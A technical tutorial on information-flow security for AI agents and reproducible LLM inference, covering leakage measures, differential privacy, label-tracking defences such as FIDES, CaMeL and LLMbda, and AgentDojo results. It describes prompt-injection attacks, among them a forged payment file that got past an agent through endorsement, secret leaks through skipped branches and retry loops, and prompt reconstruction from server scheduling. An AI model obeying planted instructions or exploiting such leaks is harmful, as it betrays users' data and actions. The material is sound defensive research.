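If $N$ secrets are equally likely and $c$ of them are consistent with the output, that run leaked $\log_2(N/c)$ bits. To get the capacity for a fixed public input, the analyst counts the different possible outputs instead of the secrets consistent with one output.

The same counts apply to a neural network. For example, a network with a single unit might output $\max(0,h-900)$, where $h$ is a secret whole number from 1 to 1,000. The output is 0 for 900 of the secrets, which leaks only 0.15 bits. Each of the other 100 secrets has its own output, which leaks all 9.97 bits. There are 101 possible outputs, so the min-entropy leakage is $\log_2 101\approx6.66$ bits.

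Larger networks have too many inputs to list, and exact counting may take too long. An approximate counter adds random constraints that each remove about half the solutions, counts the few that remain, and scales that count back up. Leakage is calculated as the logarithm of the count, so a count that is wrong by a factor of two changes the result by only one bit. Wurm cites approximate model counting as an existing approach to measuring leakage from neural networks. The method needs a finite set of secrets, so if a network takes real numbers, the analyst must choose how finely to divide them. A finer division can reveal more distinct outputs.

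### Membership inference and the bound from differential privacy

In membership inference, the secret is one bit, namely whether a particular record was in the training data. The channel has one row for models trained with the record and one for models trained without it. Suppose a test reports "in" with probability $p$ for the first kind of model and $q$ for the second, with $p\ge q$. If the record is equally likely to be in or out, the test is right with probability $(1+p-q)/2$ and leaks $\log_2(1+p-q)$ bits. The model itself may leak more, because a better test may exist.

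| $p$ | $q$ | Right guesses | Leakage | Lower bound on $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 87.5% | 0.81 bits | 2.8 |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.26 bits | 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 50.5% | 0.014 bits | 4.6 |

The last column is the audit bound $\ln(p/q)$, ignoring $\delta$ and sampling error. The test in the bottom row rarely reports "in", so it hardly improves the average guess. But its "in" reports are right 99 per cent of the time, so the average understates how exposed those records are.

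Differential privacy limits leakage for every prior. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, consider a database of $u$ people, each with one of $v$ possible values. They prove that if an algorithm satisfies the definition with $\delta=0$, its min-entropy leakage about the whole database is at most

$$u\log_2\frac{v\,e^{\varepsilon}}{v-1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Randomized response attains this bound. With $\varepsilon=\ln 3$, one patient's yes-or-no answer leaks $\log_2 1.5\approx0.58$ bits, and the answers of 1,000 patients leak 585 of the 1,000 bits in the database. Differential privacy therefore protects each patient without keeping the whole database secret. If the clinic publishes only one yes or no based on all the records, counting outputs gives a much lower limit of one bit.

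When the attacker already knows everyone else's record, the formula applies to the remaining person with $u=1$. Alvim and colleagues also state a simpler bound for this case, $\log_2 e^\varepsilon$, but at $\varepsilon=\ln 3$ it is 1.58 bits, more than the secret's one bit. *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) also improves on an earlier bound for individuals.

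A sequence is either in the training data or not, so $v=2$ for membership. VaultGemma guarantees $\varepsilon\le2$ for one training sequence, so an attacker who starts with even odds can be right at most 88 per cent of the time, which means at most 0.82 bits leak. Its $\delta$ is too small to change these figures noticeably. If a text occurs in seven sequences and $\varepsilon$ rises to 14, the bound on leakage is almost one full bit.

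The leakage bound is weaker than the definition it comes from. The test in the top row of the table refutes $\varepsilon=2$, even though its 87.5 per cent success rate is below the bound's 88 per cent limit.

Low leakage does not imply differential privacy either, because min-entropy leakage averages over outputs and so gives little weight to rare ones. An assistant that gives one in 100 diabetes patients a reply that no one without diabetes ever gets, and otherwise treats everyone alike, has a capacity of only $\log_2 1.01\approx0.014$ bits but is not differentially private for any finite $\varepsilon$.

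### Leakage from language models

Counting possible outputs gives no useful bound for free text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a reply of 100 tokens could carry up to 1,561 bits, far more than needed to reveal a diagnosis. The clinic can get a useful bound by restricting what reaches the colleague. If a separate program passes on only one of ten appointment slots, each reply leaks at most 3.32 bits, whatever the language model does, provided that the timing reveals nothing.

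A tester who can read the model's probabilities can compute the capacity of the next token exactly. For two diagnoses, the capacity is $\log_2(1+D)$, where $D$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of token probabilities. A whole reply leaks at most the sum of the worst-case leakages at each step, but this bound is often too loose. If $D$ can be as large as 0.01 at every step, the bound for 100 tokens is 1.4 bits, which is more than the one bit in a yes-or-no diagnosis.

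Memorization tests measure a different channel, from the training data to the model's replies. In Google's test, for example, VaultGemma reproduced none of about a million training excerpts. If those excerpts were a random sample, we can be 95 per cent confident that the model would reproduce fewer than about 3 in a million of its training excerpts under the same test.

To calculate leakage from a success rate, a tester also needs to know the chance of guessing the continuation without the model. That chance is high for a standard software licence, so a model that completes one may have leaked nothing. It is close to zero for a private letter, so a model that completes the letter has almost certainly leaked it.

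### When the attacker's prior is unknown

Smith assumes that the secret has a publicly known probability distribution. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone note that in practice attackers may rely on inaccurate, misleading or outdated information from social networks and forums, and they propose a version of min-entropy leakage that accounts for the attacker's beliefs. Mistaken beliefs alone don't make the ordinary measure unsafe, because posterior vulnerability is the success rate of the best possible strategy under the true distribution. An attacker who reasons from a wrong distribution does no better on average.

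The more serious risk is that the attacker knows more than the engineer assumes. Suppose the clinic treats 1,000 diagnoses as equally likely and calculates that an output with ten possible labels raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If the colleague has already narrowed the diagnosis down to two, and those two have different labels, the same output raises the chance from 50 to 100 per cent.

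The capacity bound still holds in this case, since the chance has only doubled and the limit is a factor of ten. But it limits only the factor by which the chance of success grows, not the resulting chance. A leak of 3.32 bits hardly matters for a random 64-bit key, while one bit is enough to reveal a yes-or-no diagnosis.

An engineer might therefore want to cap the leakage of every run under every prior. Yasuoka and Terauchi prove that this requirement is equivalent to noninterference, however high the cap is. If two secrets give different outputs, then for any cap, some attacker's prior makes one of those outputs so unlikely that a run producing it leaks more bits than the cap allows.

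## Noninterference for language-model agents

An agent is a language model that can call tools, functions that act outside the model, such as reading a mailbox or sending a message. Suppose the clinic turns its booking assistant into an agent that reads patients' files and emails, changes the calendar and writes to colleagues. The assistant could reveal a diagnosis through any message or calendar entry it creates. It could also follow instructions a stranger planted in an email, an attack called prompt injection.

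### One requirement, two sets of labels

The clinic needs confidentiality, which means that secrets do not influence what outsiders see, and integrity, which means that untrusted text does not influence sensitive actions. Confidentiality is the noninterference requirement that the original assistant already had to meet. For a deterministic agent with traces $T$, integrity is the same two-run formula with different labels:

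$$\forall t,t'\in T:\ \mathrm{trusted\ inputs}(t)=\mathrm{trusted\ inputs}(t')\Rightarrow\mathrm{sensitive\ actions}(t)=\mathrm{sensitive\ actions}(t')$$

Trusted inputs replace public inputs, and sensitive actions replace public outputs. If the agent makes random choices, both requirements compare probabilities instead of single outputs.

Under the integrity formula, if two runs differ only in the contents of an email from outside, the assistant must take the same sensitive actions in both. The formula treats malicious and harmless text alike, so it doesn't have to recognise every new wording of a malicious instruction, as a filter does. It also rules out some useful behaviour, such as cancelling an appointment because the patient asked for it by email.

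### How a system tracks labels

Information-flow control is a way to enforce such requirements by attaching labels to data and checking them before anything sensitive happens. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents. They trust the user's request, the developer's instructions and the descriptions of the tools. The attacker can change data from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls. For the booking assistant, the method works like this:

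1. Each tool labels the data it returns. The patient's file is trusted and secret, and an email from a stranger is untrusted and public.
2. The labels have an order. Public data may flow to places for secret data, and trusted data may flow to places for untrusted data, but not the other way round. Data derived from several sources gets the least restrictive label that covers all of them, so a summary of the file and the email is untrusted and secret.
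3. Whatever the model writes gets the combined label of everything in its conversation, because the system can't tell which parts influenced the reply.
4. If a program branches on a value, everything it does inside the branch also gets that value's label. Without this rule, a program could send the colleague a harmless "hello" only when the patient has diabetes.
5. Before each tool call, the system compares the labels with the tool's policy. It blocks a secret message to the colleague, and it blocks a calendar change that untrusted text may have influenced.

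Labels can also be sets of people. If the doctor and the nurse may read the diagnosis, and the nurse and the receptionist may read the address, then only the nurse may read a letter that contains both. For integrity, the label lists everyone who might have written the data, and combining data merges the lists.

Costa and colleagues point out that a confidentiality check alone does not stop prompt injection, although it limits the damage. An integrity check alone gives a form of robust declassification, in which the agent may release secrets but an attacker can't influence which ones.

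### How a branch not taken reveals a secret

Label tracking can miss information that flows through something a program did *not* do. Fenton described the classic example in 1974, and Denning later rewrote it as ordinary code. Here is a clinic version in which `diabetes` is secret and the other two variables start out public:

```
a = True
b = True
if diabetes: a = False
if a: b = False
if b: send_message(colleague, "ok")
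```

Suppose the system raises a variable's label only when the program actually assigns to it inside a secret branch.

| Line | Patient has diabetes | Patient does not have diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| `if diabetes: a = False` | `a` becomes False and secret | skipped, so `a` stays True and public |
| `if a: b = False` | skipped, so `b` stays True and public | `b` becomes False and stays public |
| `if b: send_message(...)` | the colleague gets a message | the colleague gets nothing |

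The message reveals the diagnosis, but the check at the tool lets it through because `b` is labeled public in both runs. The leak occurs on the second line when the patient has diabetes. The program skips the assignment that would have raised the label of `b`, so `b` stays public even though its unchanged value reveals information.

Austin and Flanagan's no-sensitive-upgrade rule stops the program when it tries to change a public variable inside a secret branch. If the patient has diabetes, the program now stops at the first `if`. Otherwise, it runs to the end. The colleague gets no message in either case.

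The rule also stops harmless programs, including one that changes `a` in this way and never uses it again. Schneider's result on monitors implies that the rule must stop some harmless programs, because it works on one run at a time.

A small leak remains. If the program ended by sending every colleague "done", a missing message would reveal that the patient has diabetes. A colleague who learns only whether the run finished gains at most one bit per run, but an attacker who can repeat the run with different questions can collect many bits.

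### What FIDES, CaMeL and LLMbda guarantee

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, an agent system that stores a tool's output in a variable when the output would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The main model receives only the variable's name. It can pass the variable to another tool or have a separate model, which has no tools, extract information from it. This lets the assistant forward a summary of an email without exposing the main model to the email's text.

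FIDES satisfies explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that secrets not affect the public results of any fixed sequence of tool calls, but it allows secrets to affect which calls the agent makes. Suppose the clinic has two tools that take no arguments. One books a short slot and the other a long slot, both in a calendar the colleague can see. An agent that chooses between them based on the diagnosis satisfies explicit secrecy but violates noninterference. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid public tool calls after the agent has read anything secret. Their proof treats the model as deterministic.

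In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the main model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before any untrusted data arrives. A separate model without tools processes that data later. Every value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and tool policies check this record. Text planted in the data can't rewrite the program, but it can still supply a value that the program uses, such as an account number.

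CaMeL has no soundness theorem. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that Fenton's example gets past CaMeL's label tracking, and that inserting an untrusted value into a string makes it trusted. CaMeL doesn't track labels in its retry loop, so an attacker could use the loop to extract a secret one bit at a time by observing which attempts the policy blocks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's exceptions, dynamic types and reflection prevent strong guarantees about information flow, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

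Garby and colleagues designed such a language, the LLMbda calculus, a small functional language with commands to send text to a model, receive a reply, and clear a conversation or copy it temporarily. Each conversation has a label, and the no-sensitive-upgrade rule also applies to it, so code inside a secret branch can't add text to a public conversation. If the model replies with code, that code runs with the label of the conversation that produced it.

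| System | Where the theorem applies | Guarantee | What may still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | one fixed agent loop | explicit secrecy | the choice and order of tool calls |
| CaMeL | no theorem | none proved | known leaks through skipped branches and retries |
| LLMbda | every program in the language | noninterference, apart from nontermination | whether a run finishes |

### Noninterference when a run can get stuck

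The LLMbda theorem has to allow for random replies and for runs that never finish, including runs that a label check stops. For one secret input, let $\mu(o)$ be the probability that the agent finishes and the observer sees outcome $o$. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of not finishing. Let $\nu$ be the same function for another secret input. Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference requires some $\omega$ such that

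$$\mu(o)\le\omega(o)\ \text{ and }\ \nu(o)\le\omega(o)\ \text{ for every } o,\qquad \sum_o\omega(o)\le 1.$$

This means that finishing more often could make the two distributions equal. The smallest candidate for $\omega$ assigns each outcome the larger of its two probabilities, so the requirement holds exactly when these larger values add up to at most 1.

Suppose the assistant tosses a fair coin to choose a slot. If it chooses the 20-minute slot, it then runs code that gets stuck when the patient has diabetes.

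| Diagnosis | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | Gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The larger values are both 0.5, so the requirement holds. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but found that this gave the wrong definition. In this example, 40 minutes has probability 1 among finished runs with diabetes and 0.5 among those without, so that comparison would reject the program even though its only fault is that it sometimes gets stuck.

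If neither version ever gets stuck, both distributions add up to 1 and must therefore be equal, which is ordinary probabilistic noninterference. Otherwise, let $s_\mu$ and $s_\nu$ be the probabilities of getting stuck. Since the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, the definition implies

$$\frac12\sum_o|\mu(o)-\nu(o)|\ \le\ \frac{s_\mu+s_\nu}{2}.$$

Both sides are 0.25 in the example. The left side counts only finished runs, so it leaves out what a colleague learns from seeing no output. If the colleague can tell that a run is stuck, the limit on the difference between the two distributions rises to the larger of $s_\mu$ and $s_\nu$, which is 0.5 here. The guarantee is therefore strong for agents that rarely get stuck, but weak if an attacker can cause secret-dependent failures at will.

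To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way to run programs, which skips every computation whose label is too secret for the observer and returns a dummy value instead. The resulting distribution is the same for every secret, and each outcome is at least as likely as in the original, so this distribution can serve as $\omega$.

The proof is checked in Lean. The interpreter that runs the agent and calls the model is also a Lean function, and the theorems cover it. The link between the interpreter and the theory assumes that each reply is an independent draw from a fixed distribution given the conversation. The proof does not cover the network call to the model. The calculus also assumes that all data sources are part of the program, but a real agent's mailbox and bank are not.

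### Endorsement

Strict noninterference would make many agents useless, so practical systems allow deliberate exceptions. Declassification makes a secret value public, and endorsement makes an untrusted value trusted.

Suppose the clinic wants to let patients cancel by email. A separate model could sort each email into "cancel", "move" or "question", and the program could endorse that category so that it can control the calendar. A stranger who writes the email can then choose among three categories, which gives at most $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits of influence, but can't add any other text. Limiting the influence doesn't limit the harm, because one wrong "cancel" still loses a patient an appointment.

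FIDES supports the same idea by including data types in its labels, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text but reject free text. Costa and colleagues did not use this option in their benchmark tests. Garby and colleagues object that such a policy makes it hard to tell whether a value accepted in a particular run was an intended exception or a leak. In LLMbda, by contrast, endorsement is an explicit command that an auditor can find in the program.

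LLMbda also limits what endorsement can do:

- Code that runs because of untrusted data can't use endorsement to make anything trusted, since its results keep the untrusted label of the context it runs in.
- Endorsement can't make a secret public. Garby and colleagues prove that noninterference for secrets still holds however the attacker chooses the untrusted inputs and whatever the program endorses.

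But a program can undo the first limit by endorsing untrusted text and then using it to generate code, because that code runs as trusted. Garby and colleagues describe a stricter form of endorsement that marks each endorsed value and prevents it from being endorsed again. They have not yet precisely defined what this guarantees.

### The banking benchmark

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents tasks in simulated workplaces and plants malicious instructions in the data they read. Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent called Randori on the benchmark's banking tasks. Randori first practises on made-up data, where it can correct its code without touching anything untrusted. It then writes a final plan, which may include endorsements, before it reads the real data.

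The evaluation combined 16 user tasks with 9 attacks and ran each of the 144 pairs three times with each of three models, for 1,296 attacked runs. It also ran the 16 tasks three times without attacks. The table shows results for the two models used with both Randori and CaMeL. Some attacked CaMeL runs did not finish, so the CaMeL figures include only completed runs.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks resisted |
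|---|---|---|---|
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 281 of 432 (65%) | 430 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 257 of 432 (59%) | 432 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policy checks, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 96 of 135 (71%) | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policy checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 104 of 144 (72%) | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 70 of 233 (30%) | 231 of 231 |
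| CaMeL with policy checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 148 of 357 (41%) | 357 of 357 |

Randori with checks completes about as many tasks as CaMeL without checks, and far more than CaMeL with checks. Because there are only 16 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the runs without attacks extend about 20 to 27 percentage points either way. Even the intervals for completion rates of 75 and 37.5 per cent overlap slightly, though the gap is clearer under attack.

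The formal proof does not explain this advantage. Randori's tool policies are looser than CaMeL's. For example, its policy for scheduling payments requires the amount to be trusted, but not the recipient. Randori can also endorse data. Disabling endorsement lowers its success rate without attacks from 65 to 54 per cent with MiMo-v2.5, and from 75 to 62.5 per cent with Qwen3.7-plus, the third model.

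CaMeL resisted 617 of 622 attacks even without policy checks, so the attack results provide little evidence about the value of label checks. Garby and colleagues explain part of this resistance by dividing the 144 pairs into two groups. Only 47 pairs really test the checks. In the other 97, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so writing the plan in advance is usually enough to stop it.

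### Why two attacks succeeded despite the theorem

Both successful attacks on Randori used the same pair and the same model, GPT-5.2. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent's plan endorsed the data from the file, so the payment tool accepted it.

These attacks do not contradict the theorem. Once a plan uses endorsement, the theorem protects only secrets, and the attacks changed an action without revealing any. Without endorsement, the checks blocked the attack but also prevented the agent from paying a genuine bill from a file. The task itself conflicts with noninterference because doing it correctly means paying whichever account the file names. Labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one if both come from the same untrusted file.

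An attack can also succeed without endorsement if it affects only what the policy lets untrusted text affect. For example, an email could make the separate model write an empty or misleading summary. Another example policy from Garby and colleagues requires a trusted subject and body for outgoing email but allows an untrusted recipient, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about who receives the message.

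### Tests with stronger attacks and longer memory

Ordinary AgentDojo attacks may now be too weak to show whether a defence works. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested CaMeL and their own system, ELBA, with four recent models on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Every model resisted all 105 attacks, even without policy checks.

They therefore simulated the worst case for ELBA. The agent reads data by passing it to a subagent, and whenever that data contained an attack, they removed the subagent's real task and left only the attacker's text. They tested each model in 735 such runs. Policy checks cut the attack success rate from 16–42 per cent, depending on the model, to zero, but they also cut the share of user tasks completed from 67–76 per cent to 40–48 per cent. This is better evidence for label checks than the banking results, because it doesn't depend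 on the model's ability to recognise an attack.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) addresses agents that remember results between requests. A forged account number that the agent saves on Monday could affect a payment on Tuesday. SPA stores each result with its label and shows the planning model only a description of the result. The planning model writes one complete plan per request and can't retry if a check rejects it, so an attacker can't use rejections as feedback. In an extended version of AgentDojo with several requests per session, 0.2 per cent of attacks succeeded. On the original benchmark none did, but turning on information-flow control reduced task completion from 53 to 29 per cent.

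### When labels spread too far

These losses support an old objection to information-flow control, that labels spread until the system allows almost nothing. Costa and colleagues measured this with GPT-4o on an agent that keeps everything in one conversation. Adding policy checks reduced its success rate from 98.8 to 37.5 per cent on banking tasks, and from 93.3 to 20 per cent on Slack tasks. With checks, FIDES reached 52.5 per cent on banking tasks and 47.6 per cent on Slack tasks. The benchmark's automatic scorer counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but none had actually succeeded.

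Hiding data in variables recovers part of the loss, but it also makes tasks harder for the model. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or called tools it didn't need. On travel tasks, replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's success rate from 41 to 68 per cent. A better model can't remove the whole loss, because in about 44 per cent of the banking tasks the right actions depend on data the agent has to read first, and some of that data is untrusted.

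Another objection is that a model's context mixes sources. Any token in the context can affect every later token, whereas an ordinary program may use one variable and ignore another. A single label for the whole conversation is safe but coarse. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from those alone, which can justify a less restrictive label. LLMbda programs can instead process untrusted text in a temporary copy of the conversation and return only the labelled result. Neither method can separate a secret from a public fact if the reply needs both.

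The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks targets it. This gives a clear baseline, but a clinic has no list of future attacks. If it treats everything in a patient's file as trusted, a forged letter scanned into the file is trusted too. The theorem would still hold for the labels the clinic chose, but the assistant could act on the forged letter.

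Labels also don't cover what a model learned in training. The LLMbda theorem compares two runs of an agent with the same model. If the model memorised a diagnosis during training, it could reveal that diagnosis in a public conversation without contradicting the theorem, because no label on the conversation records where the model learned it.

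## Determinism and reproducibility of model inference

The secrecy proof for the agent system FIDES assumes that the language model is deterministic. The clinic's simplest leak test, which replays a request with a different diagnosis and compares the replies, relies on the same assumption. This assumption often fails on real servers. Even with random sampling switched off, a model can answer the same request differently an hour later, because the server is then processing it alongside different requests from other users.

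### What has to stay the same

A language model's scores for the possible next tokens are called logits, and a sampler uses them and a random seed to pick a token. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define deterministic inference for a fixed configuration, meaning fixed model weights, number formats, hardware and software. Let $T$ contain one trace per request, let $\mathrm{out}(t)$ be the logits and tokens produced for that request so far, and write $\preceq$ for "is the beginning of". The requirement is then

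$$\forall t,t'\in T:\ \mathrm{prompt}(t)=\mathrm{prompt}(t')\land\mathrm{seed}(t)=\mathrm{seed}(t')\Rightarrow \mathrm{out}(t)\preceq\mathrm{out}(t')\ \lor\ \mathrm{out}(t')\preceq\mathrm{out}(t).$$

Two requests with the same prompt and seed must get the same bits at every position both have reached, whatever else the server was doing. This is observational determinism with the prompt and seed as public inputs, so it is a 2-safety requirement.

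People use "reproducible" for several different requirements:

| Requirement | What may differ between the two runs |
|---|---|
| Run-to-run repeatability | nothing, including the other requests on the server |
| Batch invariance | the other requests that the server processes at the same time |
| Agreement across implementations | the GPU program or the hardware |
| Reproducible training | the place and time of training, while the resulting weights must be identical |

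The definition from Qin and colleagues covers repeatability, batch invariance and several other scheduling choices. It doesn't cover different implementations or training.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so rounding can make a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, the total stays at 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time. If it adds the numbers in pairs, 1000 + 4 still gives 1000, but 4 + 4 gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

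A GPU runs programs called kernels, each of which performs an operation such as multiplying two matrices. Every entry of the result is a long sum. When the server processes many requests in one batch, the kernel can give each of the GPU's cores whole sums to compute. With a small batch this would leave cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial totals. In the example, the total is 1000 when one core computes it and 1010 when two cores do. The number of requests on the server therefore affects how each request's results are rounded.

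*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, argues that running a language model normally involves no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. It therefore rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because cores finish in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time. A server would repeat its outputs if it received exactly the same requests at the same moments, but no single user can arrange that.

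Most rounding differences don't change the generated text. They do when two tokens have almost equal scores and rounding reverses their order. The model then continues from different text, so later tokens can also differ. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, first one at a time and then under load. The two replies to each request often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs had almost no matching stretches after the first mismatch.

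### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", with the sampler set to always take the highest-scoring token. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City". The test used only one prompt, so 80 may not be typical of other prompts or servers.

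The fix is to add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the batch. For matrix multiplication, the developers used one kernel configuration for all batch sizes, which was about 20 per cent slower than the standard library. Attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, needed a different approach, because a long text must be split among cores to run fast. A standard kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, but use a different number of pieces for a different workload. The developers' version sets the piece size at 256, so 1,000 tokens are always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

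With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. This last version was about 60 per cent slower than normal, but the developers had barely optimised the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode built on this work for SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. vLLM, another such program, has a similar mode.

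### Other users' requests as the secret input

Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, define batch invariance with a formula over pairs of batches. Let $K(x,c)$ be the output for request $x$ when $c$ describes the rest of the batch, including its size, its contents and the position of $x$. A kernel is batch invariant if

$$K(x,c)=K(x,c')\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and all } c,c'.$$

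Noninterference for the deterministic booking assistant required that $f(r,d)=f(r,d')$ for every request $r$ and all diagnoses $d$ and $d'$. The two conditions have the same form, with other users' requests in place of the diagnosis.

A server without batch invariance therefore leaks some information about its other users. If the Qwen server was otherwise repeatable, its 80 different replies to one prompt imply a channel capacity of at least $\log_2 80\approx6.3$ bits. Most of the leaked information is probably about how busy the server was rather than what anyone wrote. Conde, Qi and colleagues (*Reproducible by Seed?*, 2026) tested this with an image model. With the batch size fixed at eight, changing the other seven requests or moving the target request within the batch left the image identical in all 120 comparisons.

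Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Qin and colleagues note that if each part accepts only a limited number of tokens, one user's computation can depend on another user's tokens. They also cite an attack that reconstructs other users' prompts from the order in which a server handles requests. Bitwise identical outputs don't prevent this attack, because that order is not part of the output.

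AI agents now write GPU kernels too, and developers usually judge the results by speed and approximate correctness. Bao and colleagues found that 19 of 83 published agent-written kernels that process batches were not batch invariant. One of them split a sum into a number of pieces that depended on the batch size. Their tool, BIEvolve, searches the source code for such dependencies, much as label tracking looks for secrets that reach a public output. It then runs the same input in different batches and compares the outputs bit by bit. Adding the tool to three kernel-writing agents raised the share of batch-invariant kernels from 67.6 to 91.9 per cent and kept 91.8 per cent of the average speed gain.

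### LLM-42: decode, verify and roll back

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one user needs determinism. LLM-42 uses the ordinary fast kernels and checks their tokens afterwards. It relies on the fact that most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the input has the same shape. With a checking window of four tokens, it works like this:

1. The server processes the prompt in a reproducible way and obtains a first token, $T_0$.
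2. The fast kernels generate three candidate tokens in whatever batch is available.
3. A verifier runs the same model on $T_0$ and the three candidates together. The input always has the same shape, so the order of summation is fixed. The verifier computes its own token for each of the next four positions.
4. If all three candidates match, the server releases them together with the verifier's fourth token. If the second candidate is wrong, the server keeps the first, takes the second from the verifier and discards the third.
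5. The verifier's intermediate results replace those of the fast kernels, so that hidden rounding differences can't affect later tokens.

Every check yields at least one new token, so generation can't get stuck. A rollback shifts where later windows begin, so the method needs kernels that compute the same result for a token at any position in the window. Gond and colleagues report that most of the commonly used kernels do this.

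They compared the speed of LLM-42 with that of SGLang in a small test:

| Requests running together | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 10, none deterministic | 845 |
| 11, none deterministic | 931 |
| 11, one deterministic, SGLang's deterministic mode | 415 |
| 11, one deterministic, LLM-42 | 911 |

On larger workloads, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24 to 36 per cent. Even when every request had to be deterministic, LLM-42 was faster than that mode in seven of eight workloads and 6 per cent slower in the eighth. Rollbacks made the server recompute the largest share of tokens, 11 per cent, when the prompts were long scientific papers.

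These figures only partly reflect two drawbacks of the LLM-42 prototype. Each check briefly pauses all requests, including those that don't need determinism. The prototype also can't reuse stored results when prompts share the same beginning, which would add a lot of computation for an agent that sends the same long instructions with every call.

### What Vosti specifies and proves

The rest of the batch is only one of the things that vary on a server. The server may also split a long prompt into chunks of different sizes, process a token as part of a prompt in one run and generate it in another, or reuse cached results from an earlier request. Qin and colleagues tested all four kinds of variation and counted how often the complete set of logits matched bit for bit:

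| Server and attention kernel | Model | Different batch | Different chunks | Prompt or generated | Cache reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | Llama3.1-8B | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | Gemma3-4B | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
| SGLang deterministic, FA3 | Gemma3-4B | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | Llama3.1-8B | 296/296 | 90/90 | 3/384 | 13/14 |
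| Vosti, Triton | both | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |

A server that passes with one model can fail with another. This happens partly because Gemma limits some attention steps to recent tokens, and how the FA3 kernel handles this limit depends on the longest text in the batch. Qin and colleagues don't call the mismatches bugs, since the existing modes guarantee less than the paper's definition requires. A mismatch in the logits can also leave the chosen token unchanged.

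Vosti is their own server, and its proof has two parts. The first covers the engine, which schedules requests and manages the cache. Let $\mathrm{Forward}(W,h)$ be the logits that configuration $W$ gives for the text $h$ when computed alone with an empty cache. The engine proof shows that every output equals $\mathrm{Forward}(W,h)$, where $h$ is the request's prompt plus the tokens generated so far. Two requests with the same prompt and seed therefore get the same logits for the first token, so the sampler picks the same token for both, and the same argument applies to each later token.

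The proof depends mainly on one invariant, that every cached value equals what a fresh computation on the same text would give. To maintain it, the engine reuses a cached page only after comparing the actual tokens, because two different texts could share a hash. It also never overwrites a page that other requests may use.

The second part of the proof covers the kernels. An automated tool compares two runs of a kernel, such as one with a full batch and one with a single request. It checks that both runs perform the same operations in the same order on equal inputs when computing the chosen request. As with alternating copies in self-composition, the tool only has to show that the runs agree after each step, so it doesn't need a theory of rounding. Attention is harder because one run may process later tokens that the chosen token must ignore. The tool proves that these extra steps don't change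 the chosen token's result.

To make this possible, Vosti chooses its kernel settings once, from the model and the hardware, and never retunes them while running.

### What the proof assumes and what Vosti costs

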